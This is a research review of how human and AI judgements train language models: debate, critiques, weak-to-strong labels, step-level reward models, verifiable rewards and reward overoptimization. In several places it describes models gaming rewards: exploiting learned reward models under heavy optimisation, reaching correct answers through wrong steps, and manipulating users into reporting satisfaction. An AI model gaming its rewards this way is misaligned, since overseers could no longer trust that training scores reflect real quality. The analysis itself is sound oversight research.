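### Training on labels from a weaker judge

Assistance tries to make the judge better. OpenAI's Superalignment team also tested whether a strong model could learn well from a judge who stays weak. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label examples, with many mistakes, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. They measured success by how much of the distance the strong model covered between its weak teacher and a copy of itself trained on correct labels:

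recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling was 90%, the student would have recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on ordinary language tasks, and more when an extra term in the loss favored its own confident answers over the teacher's. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

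The student can outperform its teacher because it already learned much about the task in pretraining, and the labels mostly specify which task to do. This is the same latent ability seen in the experiments on instructions and summaries. This result does not show that weak judgements can teach a model something it lacks. GPT-4 may also avoid copying a small model's mistakes more easily than people's mistakes, because it learned to imitate human writing.

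Later theory fits this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces the student's main limits to the weak teacher's quality and the training objective. A student that trains for too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced human raters with a model for one part of the training. The model read two answers and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer, and its choices trained the reward model for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful, so the method worked. But most people can recognise that an answer helps someone to break into a neighbour's wireless network, so the model saved them labour and unpleasant reading rather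 than supplying expertise they lacked. A principle asking for the more accurate medical answer would not help a model that did not know which answer that was. The success is therefore little evidence about expert tasks, where it is hard to find a judge who can be right.

### Which judgements trained a model

The table sorts the experiments up to the cut-off date by what the researchers did with the judgements.

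| Study | Help for the judge | Use of the judgements | Result for a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Model-written summaries of the parts | Training | Better than imitation on whole books; no clear gain from training on the upper levels |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, one round | Human-written arguments | Measured only | None trained |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two rounds | Arguments and rebuttals | Measured only | None trained |
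| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Model-written critiques | Measured only | None trained |
| Anthropic, 2022, sandwiching | Conversation with a chatbot | Measured only | None trained |
| Anthropic, 2022, Constitutional AI | None; a model judged by written principles | Training | Less harmful, on a task that lay raters can judge |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Debate, mostly between people | Measured only | None trained |
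| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | None; a weak model supplied the labels | Training | Better than the weak model, worse than with correct labels |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Debate between models | Measured only | None trained |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Debate between models, with model judges | Measured only | None trained |
| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Model-written critiques of code | Measured only; the training was of the critic | None reported |

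Only the work on books trained a model on judgements that people could not have made in the time available without help. Its task was slow to judge, but judging it required no expertise. None of these experiments trained a model on assisted human judgements of tasks that lay raters lack the knowledge to judge, though laboratories may have done so privately.

It was reasonable to measure first whether assistance makes people more accurate, because if it doesn't, training on their judgements wastes money. But the measurements are no substitute for doing the training. A critic that catches most bugs in today's code has been tested on code that nobody has optimised to get past it. Once a model trains on judgements made with the critic's help, the bugs that remain will tend to be the ones the critic misses.

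### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have used topics that require expertise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries and recorded what each judge believed beforehand, so that prior knowledge would not be mistaken for an effect of the debate. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, which still left them wrong about two times in five. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 51% to 58%. The paper presents this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of transfer.

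The weaker AI judges in the same study did not correct themselves in this way, as the study's title indicates. That complicates using language models as cheap substitutes for people in such experiments. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on mathematics and logic came from AI judges, and people might have done better.

Debate depends on the truth having some advantage in an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in conversations with a single AI system. When people were unsure of the answer, the system was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. In the experiment that compared AI systems with human persuaders, the truth had a smaller advantage for the AI systems. A rater on a hard task is usually unsure, so a lone assistant gives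 little protection against false claims. Khan and colleagues had found that the truth did have an advantage when a second system argued back, although their questions came with a text to quote from.

It can also be hard to give people meaningful help when the assistant is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports this difficulty in two studies of people who judged with an AI system's output in front of them, knowing that it was correct most of the time but not always. People who have already seen a plausible answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. This habit does the most damage when the answer is wrong, which is also when a judge is most needed.

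*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more relevant to training because it evaluates debate as a way to assign rewards to answers. The judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, and in a debate also sees a critic's argument about that answer. As the title states, debate helped weak judges reward stronger models. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared several kinds of oversight using Elo ratings for the overseer and the system it oversees. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in rating, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

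## What preference training added in exams, mathematics and code before September 2024

The most direct way to test the premise about skill is to give a model the same exam before and after training it on people's judgements. Developers published few such comparisons before September 2024. In most of them, the raters had judged ordinary chat, so the results show how this training affected harder abilities that it did not target.

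### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the comparison closest to this test. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4 before and after preference training. The exams ranged from university entrance tests to a self-assessment for doctors and three sommelier theory exams. The pretrained model (the base model) averaged 73.7%, and the preference-trained model averaged 74.0%.

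Each prompt included worked answers from a similar exam, so the base model had examples to follow. Such examples remove much of the advantage InstructGPT had over GPT-3, which often failed to answer the question at all.

After preference training, GPT-4's scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and most of these changes are probably noise. The score on one mathematics competition rose from 20% to 32%, which is three more correct answers out of 25. Microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%, or four questions out of 30. The score on the largest exam, the doctors' self-assessment with 1,080 questions, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, or about 35 questions. The model gained about 23 questions out of 979 on the wine exams. Neither of these last two changes is clearly more than chance. The medical exam is the closest in the table to the warfarin question, and its result doesn't suggest that preference training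 taught GPT-4 any medicine.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability in exams comes mainly from pretraining. That is a fair reading of the table, but the table can't show what preference training aimed at chemistry or law would do. OpenAI withheld its data and training method, so outsiders don't know whether raters ever compared two answers to a chemistry problem. It also left essays and other free-response questions out of the comparison, because its way of collecting answers probably favoured the model trained to follow instructions. Human judgement might add most on those questions, since they have no answer key.

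Preference training did help on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. The base GPT-4 model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the preference-trained model was much better than both. For example, GPT-4 could avoid repeating the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. Internet training text contains both the saying and its refutation, so preference training may mostly have changed which of the two the model repeats. OpenAI had not checked whether its preference data contained questions from the test.

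Preference training also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The base model was highly calibrated on a sample of exam questions from MMLU, but the preference-trained model was significantly worse. This matters on hard tasks because someone who cannot check an answer needs to know how far to trust it.

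A stronger model can still be better calibrated than a weaker one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at similar confidence. The two models differ in far more than preference training, so this comparison does not measure its effect. Overconfidence has persisted. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 answered 30% of a set of questions correctly, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 46 percentage points.

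### What InstructGPT lost, and how OpenAI got most of it back

OpenAI had already seen preference training make a model worse at some tasks in its work on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule. The table shows the largest models' results when each prompt included a few examples. The last column is for the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT.

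| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After imitating demonstrations | After preference training | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

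Some of the loss may come from the scoring. The first three benchmarks are scored by comparing an answer's wording with a stored answer, so a model that has learned to write full, helpful sentences can lose points for a correct answer. But preference training also lowered the score on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice. Scores rose on a few benchmarks. On one where the model judges whether a passage supports a conclusion, accuracy rose from 61% to 71%, but imitating demonstrations had already raised it to 70%.

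To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and log π(z) is higher when the model predicts that passage better. The constant γ, set to 27.8, controls how much this counts. The model therefore continues to train on predicting text while it learns to give answers that raters prefer. Raters liked the resulting answers about as much as before. Scores recovered on every benchmark where they had fallen, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on translation and, without examples in the prompt, on SQuAD.

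When Ouyang and colleagues raised the drift penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value on their smallest model, some scores still did not recover. A model can apparently stay close to its starting point on customers' prompts and still get worse at tasks those prompts rarely involve. By their count, only about 18% of the prompts asked for the classification and question answering that public benchmarks tend to measure. The losses therefore resulted partly from what OpenAI's customers wanted, and are weak evidence about what human judgement can teach in principle.

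### Larger models gained where small ones lost

Anthropic ran the same kind of test on models of many sizes. Askell and colleagues had found in 2021 that modest alignment methods helped larger models more and did not make them less capable. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices and averaged the models' scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

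Preference training made small models much worse. It improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained only the question, but made little difference when the prompt also included a few solved examples. If a few examples can replace it, the training probably mainly taught the models what sort of answer to give. Bai and colleagues noted that the crowdworkers had talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better.

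They asked directly whether preference training teaches new skills or only makes a model concentrate on part of what it already does. Their evidence was a pattern in the training curves. For much of the training, the gain in reward was proportional to the square root of the divergence from the starting model:

gain in reward ∝ √KL(π ‖ ρ)

This square-root relationship is expected while the model changes only slightly. For a change of size d, the reward rises in proportion to d, while the divergence rises in proportion to d² because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues noted that picking the best of several samples from the original model gives a similar curve, and they conjectured that a model still on this curve is reusing existing behaviour. Most of their training fell in that range.

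The preference signal also weakened as the models improved. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from the earliest models, 70% for answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% for answers from the most heavily trained models. Asked where the word "gaol" comes from, one of the trained models gave a fluent answer with mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to notice. Bai and colleagues wrote that human feedback no longer penalises errors properly once they become this subtle. If so, training on unaided judgements stops improving accuracy roughly when raters stop noticing errors.

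### Mathematics, where people can mark every step

The optimists' case is strongest in mathematics. People can often follow a solution line by line even if they could not have found it themselves, and a wrong line usually leads to a wrong result. Many problems also have a known answer, so researchers can measure progress without relying on anyone's opinion.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of word problems at primary and lower secondary school level. They asked people to mark the first step with a major mistake in solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model, and showed them the problem and a reference solution for comparison. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on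 1,560 solutions.

The researchers trained one reward model on these labels. They trained another on labels that required no human judgement. A program compared each solution's final number with the known answer, and marked every step correct if the two matched and incorrect if they did not.

The human labels also depended on known answers. The people marking steps had a correct solution beside them, which no rater has on an unsolved problem. The researchers also used the answers to focus the labelling on problems the model usually got wrong. Because 1,560 human-labelled solutions were too few to train a reward model from scratch, they started from a copy of the reward model trained on the program's labels. That model had already been trained on up to 96 attempts at each of about 7,100 problems, so most of the new model's information about correct solutions came from the program.

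### Choosing a solution and training the solver

As with WebGPT's answers, a reward model can pick among many solutions, which leaves the model that writes them unchanged, or it can supply the reward for training that model. Only the second use tests the premise about skill.

To pick a solution, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 and added up the scores of all those that reached the same final answer f:

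total(f) = sum of s(y) over every solution y that ends in f

where s(y) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that solution y is correct. They chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and one ends in 18 with a score of 0.9. A simple vote would choose 12, but the totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so this method chooses 18.

During training, the model generated many solutions or steps, a program or reward model selected the good ones, and the model then learned to imitate them. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems with a wrong final answer.

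| How the solver was trained | One answer | Most common of 96 answers | Answer chosen by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Then rewarded for correct final answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Then rewarded by the model that learned from final answers | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Then rewarded by the model that learned from human step labels | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

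Choosing among many answers reduced errors far more than training the solver did. Taking the most common of 96 answers roughly halved the original solver's errors, and choosing with a reward model cut them to about a third. Training the solver with a reward model based on human labels of solution steps lowered the error on a single answer from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training it with a program that checked only the final number lowered the error nearly as much, and training it with a reward model that had learned from those final numbers lowered it more than either. When a reward model chose among the answers, training on human labels removed another 1.2 percentage points of error, or about 16 problems.

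Step labels were supposed to help more with the reasoning than with the final answers. Uesato and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps. Without a reward model, 11.4% of the first solver's correct answers contained a wrong step. When a reward model chose the solution, the figure was 4.4% if the model had learned from final answers and 3.5% if from step labels. The checkers disagreed too often for the difference between the two reward models to mean much.

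A solver trained only with rewards for final answers, without first imitating written solutions, made errors in its steps in 19.8% of the problems it answered correctly. In one problem, about a man who changes his face mask, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total of 12.

The reward model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it learned to judge steps because a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warned against expecting the same result outside mathematics. Bad steps rarely lead to correct answers in mathematics, but in other work a bad method can earn a high rating, for example when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

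OpenAI repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), collecting about 800,000 step labels on solutions to harder, competition-style problems. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the reward model trained on these labels chose a correct one for 78% of 500 test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers and 70% for a majority vote among the solutions. The researchers again used known answers to guide the labelling, by sending labellers solutions that a reward model rated highly but that had the wrong final answer.

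This is good evidence that people's judgements can teach a reward model to recognise sound reasoning in problems that many people could not solve. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning with the reward model would improve the solver, because Lightman and colleagues did not try this. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) agrees that reward models for steps have more potential than those for final answers, but notes that step-level models need more high-quality data.

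Researchers soon found a way to make step labels without people. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method. A model starts from a half-finished solution and completes it many times, and the value of the last step is the share of completions that reach the known answer:

value of step t ≈ correct completions from step t ÷ all completions from step t

If eight of ten completions reach the correct answer from the third step but only one of ten does from the fourth, the fourth step probably contains the mistake. Counting correct completions could therefore replace human judges in mathematics, where step labels had worked best. This method doesn't work for the warfarin question because there is no stored answer to check completions against.

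Later work has stayed close to mathematics and logic. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on rewarding steps is still concentrated in areas where logic can verify them. *ScalePRM* (2025) attempts to train reward models that score steps without using known answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses OpenAI's human labels as a baseline for a newer method, which counts a proof as correct if its translation into the formal language Lean compiles and a second model confirms that the translation matches.

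Uesato and colleagues recommended judging steps mainly where no reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists. They said people would need to understand the steps to judge them, and suggested using debate or similar help to extend what people can understand. Experiments in mathematics could not test this recommendation, because mathematics already has a reliable measure of the outcome.

### A gain that appeared only in written working

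Ordinary preference training can also improve mathematics scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), published a month after the cut-off date, compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on demonstrations with the same model after reinforcement learning on a reward model. When the models wrote out their working, accuracy on GSM8K was 55% before reinforcement learning and 74% after. This gain is much larger than GPT-4's exam table would suggest.

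When the model had to answer immediately, however, its accuracy went from 12% to 11%. The training evidently improved how it wrote out solutions, but not its accuracy when it answered without writing one out. Open training recipes of that period often used comparisons made by AI models as well as by people, so human judgement cannot explain all of the improvement.

After preference training, the model's accuracy when it showed its working rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 44% to 26%. If the error came entirely from overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was above 98% both before and after training, and calibration improved only because more of its answers were right.

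### Preference data and tests in code

Bai and colleagues tested whether preference training would carry over to programming. They took models already trained on Python code and gave them preference training on the usual conversations, which included almost no code. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes short functions that are then run. Preference training lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, as on the other benchmarks.

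The improvement held when a model had up to 100 attempts and needed only one to pass. If training had only made the model's most likely answers more likely, the advantage should have shrunk as attempts increased. But Bai and colleagues called the gain modest, and the model without preference training did slightly better than the trained one when its prompt included a couple of code examples. Preference training brought no improvement when the prompt contained faulty code.

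The laboratories' main models offer less evidence. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model solved 67% of HumanEval problems but gave no figure for the model after preference training. The preference-trained model solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode and 3 of 45 hard ones. OpenAI gave no LeetCode scores for the base model, so these results don't show how much preference training contributed.

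Meta published more about its methods. For Llama 2, in July 2023, it collected over a million human comparisons, but people judged the finished chatbot on prompts that included no coding or reasoning problems. The report on Llama 3, a year later, is much more informative. About 7% of the human comparisons for Llama 3 concerned code. In each round of training, a reward model picked the best of several answers for Llama 3 to imitate. Meta then trained Llama 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

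Meta also generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. For many of them, a model wrote a solution and tests, a program ran the tests, and the model revised the solution if it failed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. Meta had found that training its largest model on code the model itself had written did not help, and could do harm, until Meta ran the code and used the results to decide what to keep.

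Tests can reveal that a function returns the wrong value for an empty list, while a person comparing answers can see that nobody will be able to maintain the code. Meta did not publish a version of Llama 3 trained without the human comparisons of code, or one trained without the tests, so how much each contributed to the model's final coding ability is unknown, though Meta's account of failed attempts suggests that the tests were responsible for much of the improvement in correctness.

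### The gap in expert science

In mathematics and code, answers and tests could substitute for the expertise that raters lacked. Rein and colleagues (2023) built GPQA to study questions whose answers are harder to judge. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having web access and spending over half an hour on each question. GPT-4 scored 39%, about a third of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to the experts' score.

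The non-experts barely did better than guessing, even after half an hour with a search engine. A reward model trained on the choices of ordinary raters like them would learn mostly noise, or a preference for whatever sounds scientific. Developers could hire physicists and chemists instead, and some did. No comparison published before September 2024 appears to isolate the effect of preference training on GPQA scores, whether the judges were experts or not.

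Scores on a selected subset of 198 questions still rose, from 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported by Anthropic in June 2024, to above 90% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by early 2026. The later gains followed the spread of training on verifiable rewards, so they cannot be credited to human judgement.

The laboratories' aims explain part of this silence. They were building chat products, so they collected judgements of the answers that customers wanted. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts for GPT-4, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, but it asked them to look for dangers. It described only one use of their data in detail, which was to make the model better at refusing requests for dangerous chemicals.

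## Why verifiable rewards took over, and what that shows about preference training

Between September 2024 and January 2025, OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek each described models that they had trained with verifiable rewards. OpenAI and DeepSeek reported far larger gains in competition mathematics than any published for preference training. The difference has four likely explanations. Learned rewards may break down under heavy optimisation, developers may have spent too little compute on preference training, earlier base models may have been too weak to benefit, or raters who scored finished answers may not have rewarded models for working at length. The forecasts of 2020–2023 had a basic flaw if learned rewards were the problem, but they may only have been early if the problem was compute or weak base models.

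### Before and after on one mathematics test

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-problem exam for the strongest secondary-school students in the United States. Every answer is a number, so a program can mark it. The table shows the share of the 2024 problems that each model solved per attempt, averaged over many attempts.

| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
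| o1-preview | 44.6% |
| o1 | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, before reinforcement learning | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the same model afterwards | 77.9% |

The first three figures come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1. OpenAI did not describe the model o1 started from, so GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than their reinforcement learning.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made a cleaner comparison. They took a model that had only been pretrained and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded those that matched the stored result or passed the tests. The program also rewarded the correct layout. The model's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points, and a majority vote among 16 answers raised it further, to 86.7%.

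*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the best models had saturated the AIME, so in 2026 AIME scores no longer distinguish the leading systems.

The gains were uneven across subjects. On GPQA's expert science questions, o1 scored 93% in physics compared with GPT-4o's 60%, but only 69% in biology compared with 62%. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to hard, open-ended prompts without telling them which model wrote which. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but its much better reasoning on checkable problems did not lead them to prefer it on some natural language tasks, the group that includes writing.

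### What each stage of training added in Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages and published the scores after each. The models first imitated demonstrations, then learned from comparisons by direct preference optimisation, and finally trained on about 30,000 prompts whose answers could be checked automatically. Half were mathematics problems, and the rest contained instructions that a program can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

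| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 31.5 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| Then comparisons | 42.0 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| Then verifiable rewards | 43.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the comparisons, and verifiable rewards added less than two points. Only the largest model gained more from verifiable rewards, and nearly half of its 7.4-point gain made up for what it had lost in the previous stage.

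Training on comparisons can therefore raise scores in competition mathematics. This is weak support for the optimists, because language models made the judgements that human raters make in ordinary preference training. Many of the answers also came from other language models, so Tülu 3 may have learned some of its mathematics from their solutions. When Lambert and colleagues skipped the comparisons and went straight to verifiable rewards in an experiment on school word problems, the model eventually earned the same rewards in training, but starting from the stronger model, already trained on comparisons, usually gave better test scores.

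### Learned rewards under heavy optimisation

Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of DeepSeek's reasoning training because they had found that a model learns to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward models to keep up takes more compute and complicates the process. They did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety when they trained the final R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked the same exploitation. Even the 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward came from another DeepSeek model.

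That final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, from 62% to 88%, and its AIME score from 78% to 80%. The stage also included more training on checkable problems, so the learned rewards may not have caused even the two-point AIME gain.

If learned rewards are the main obstacle, real quality should rise at first and then fall as a model trains against a fixed reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), two years before o1. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored its answers with the gold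 model to check whether they were really improving.

The gold score followed a simple curve for each method of optimisation:

picking the best of n answers: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so d measures how far the model has moved. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, then falls as the β term grows. For picking the best of n, the improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. At that point the model is no better than when training began, although the smaller reward model still scores it much higher.

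Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers had relied on the drift penalty to prevent exploitation, but it acted only like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score that a model could reach at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

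Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to them, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of real quality. It is also hard to calculate how many comparisons a much longer training run would need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

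The gold model is right by definition, so the experiment measures only how far a reward model departs from its raters, not the mistakes raters make on hard tasks.

This explanation has limits, because light optimisation against a learned score can work well even in mathematics. OpenAI's o1 solved 93% of the AIME problems when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 of its answers, compared with 83% for a majority vote among 64. Picking the best of 1,000 shifts the output by only about 5.9 nats of KL divergence (ln 1,000 minus 0.999), much less than a long reinforcement learning run can. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues also got better results from a learned reward than from checking final answers alone, after only modest training.

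Automatic checks also have limits. As Lambert and colleagues weakened the drift penalty, their models moved further from the starting point and usually did worse on average across all benchmarks, even as they improved on the problems being checked. They also found that adding a reward model's score to the check gave worse and less stable results than the check alone. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward in the same training setup, but it covers only one set of school mathematics problems.

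### How much compute preference training received

Preference training took little compute. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 and used about 300,000 sampled answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer for most of the training and twice that at the end.

If low spending explains the difference, preference training on a larger scale should have produced similar gains. Scale plausibly matters, since o1's AIME score rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, but that training used checkable answers. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured predict that extra training against a fixed reward model eventually makes a model worse, so a developer with ten times the compute would also have needed a better reward model.

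Tülu 3 reports a small comparison of direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with a reward model. Reinforcement learning used about 14 times as many machine-hours (28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one) and produced slightly lower average scores. The developers had not tuned it carefully and thought more compute or tuning might improve it.

A fairer test would increase the number of fresh human comparisons along with the compute, but that would soon become expensive. At two minutes each, judging R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would take about 177,000 hours, or more than two years for 40 full-time contractors, and two minutes is too short to read thousands of tokens of mathematics. Developers could run a program that many times at little cost. Low spending therefore partly reflected the limits of human judgement.

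### Base models that rarely found the right answer

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes this easy to see. It compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

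A model that solves a problem one time in six has a 95% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 1.6% for a model that solves it one time in 1,000. Verifiable rewards should therefore have done little for weak base models, however much compute developers used. Preference training also could not have rewarded a correct method that the models never tried.

Attempts to use verifiable rewards before 2024 fit this prediction. Lambert and colleagues describe their method as a simpler version of work by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022 and Hoffman and colleagues in 2023, who had models improve their reasoning using their own successful attempts. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues also rewarded a 70-billion-parameter model for correct final answers, but its error rate on school word problems fell by only six percentage points. These projects were small, though, so they fit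 the explanation about compute equally well.

DeepSeek's base model had a large head start, with 671 billion parameters and training on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues noted that its training text contained many worked examples of reasoning and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They believed this text let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

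Weak base models can explain the disappointing results of 2022 better than those of 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so it must already have had a base model strong enough for this kind of training. Yet GPT-4o, released that May, solved fewer than one in ten AIME problems. By then, something was missing from the training that came after pretraining.

### Why finished answers could reward long working

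Raters had mostly compared finished answers. According to this explanation, a model got no credit for checking its steps or trying a second method, so it never learned to do either. In its simplest form, the explanation implies that any reward based only on the result will fail in the same way.

R1-Zero is a counterexample. It was rewarded only for its final answer and its formatting, yet its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Training encouraged longer reasoning because it made correct answers more likely. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, response length and accuracy both jumped. Lambert and colleagues had capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may be one reason Tülu 3 gained less from verifiable rewards.

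A better version of the explanation is that people dislike reading long working. Before o1, a model's working usually appeared in the answer that raters judged. Someone who asks about warfarin does not want to read 5,000 words of false starts, so a rater would probably mark down an answer that included them, even if they led to better advice. OpenAI hides o1's working and shows users a summary. DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

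Training on demonstrations had the same gap. Guo and colleagues observed that the solutions people write often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model would benefit from learning. To test examples that include these steps, they selected a few thousand correct solutions by R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite the working in a more natural style, and trained the original base model to imitate the rewritten solutions. It then solved 59% of the AIME problems, up from 16%. Imitation could therefore produce much of the gain from reinforcement learning once good examples of long working were available, which suggests that the base model already had much of the necessary mathematics.

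People's preferences about how a model writes out its reasoning can also conflict slightly with accuracy. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. The answers became easier to read, but the model's performance fell a little.

If this version is right, preference training might have produced some of the same behaviour if raters had judged only a short final answer and had not seen the model's long working. The published experiments do not test this. It would have depended on raters recognising when the final answer was better. On AIME problems they would have needed the answer key, and a program could have used the key to check the answers instead.

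### A grader trained on expert-scored proofs

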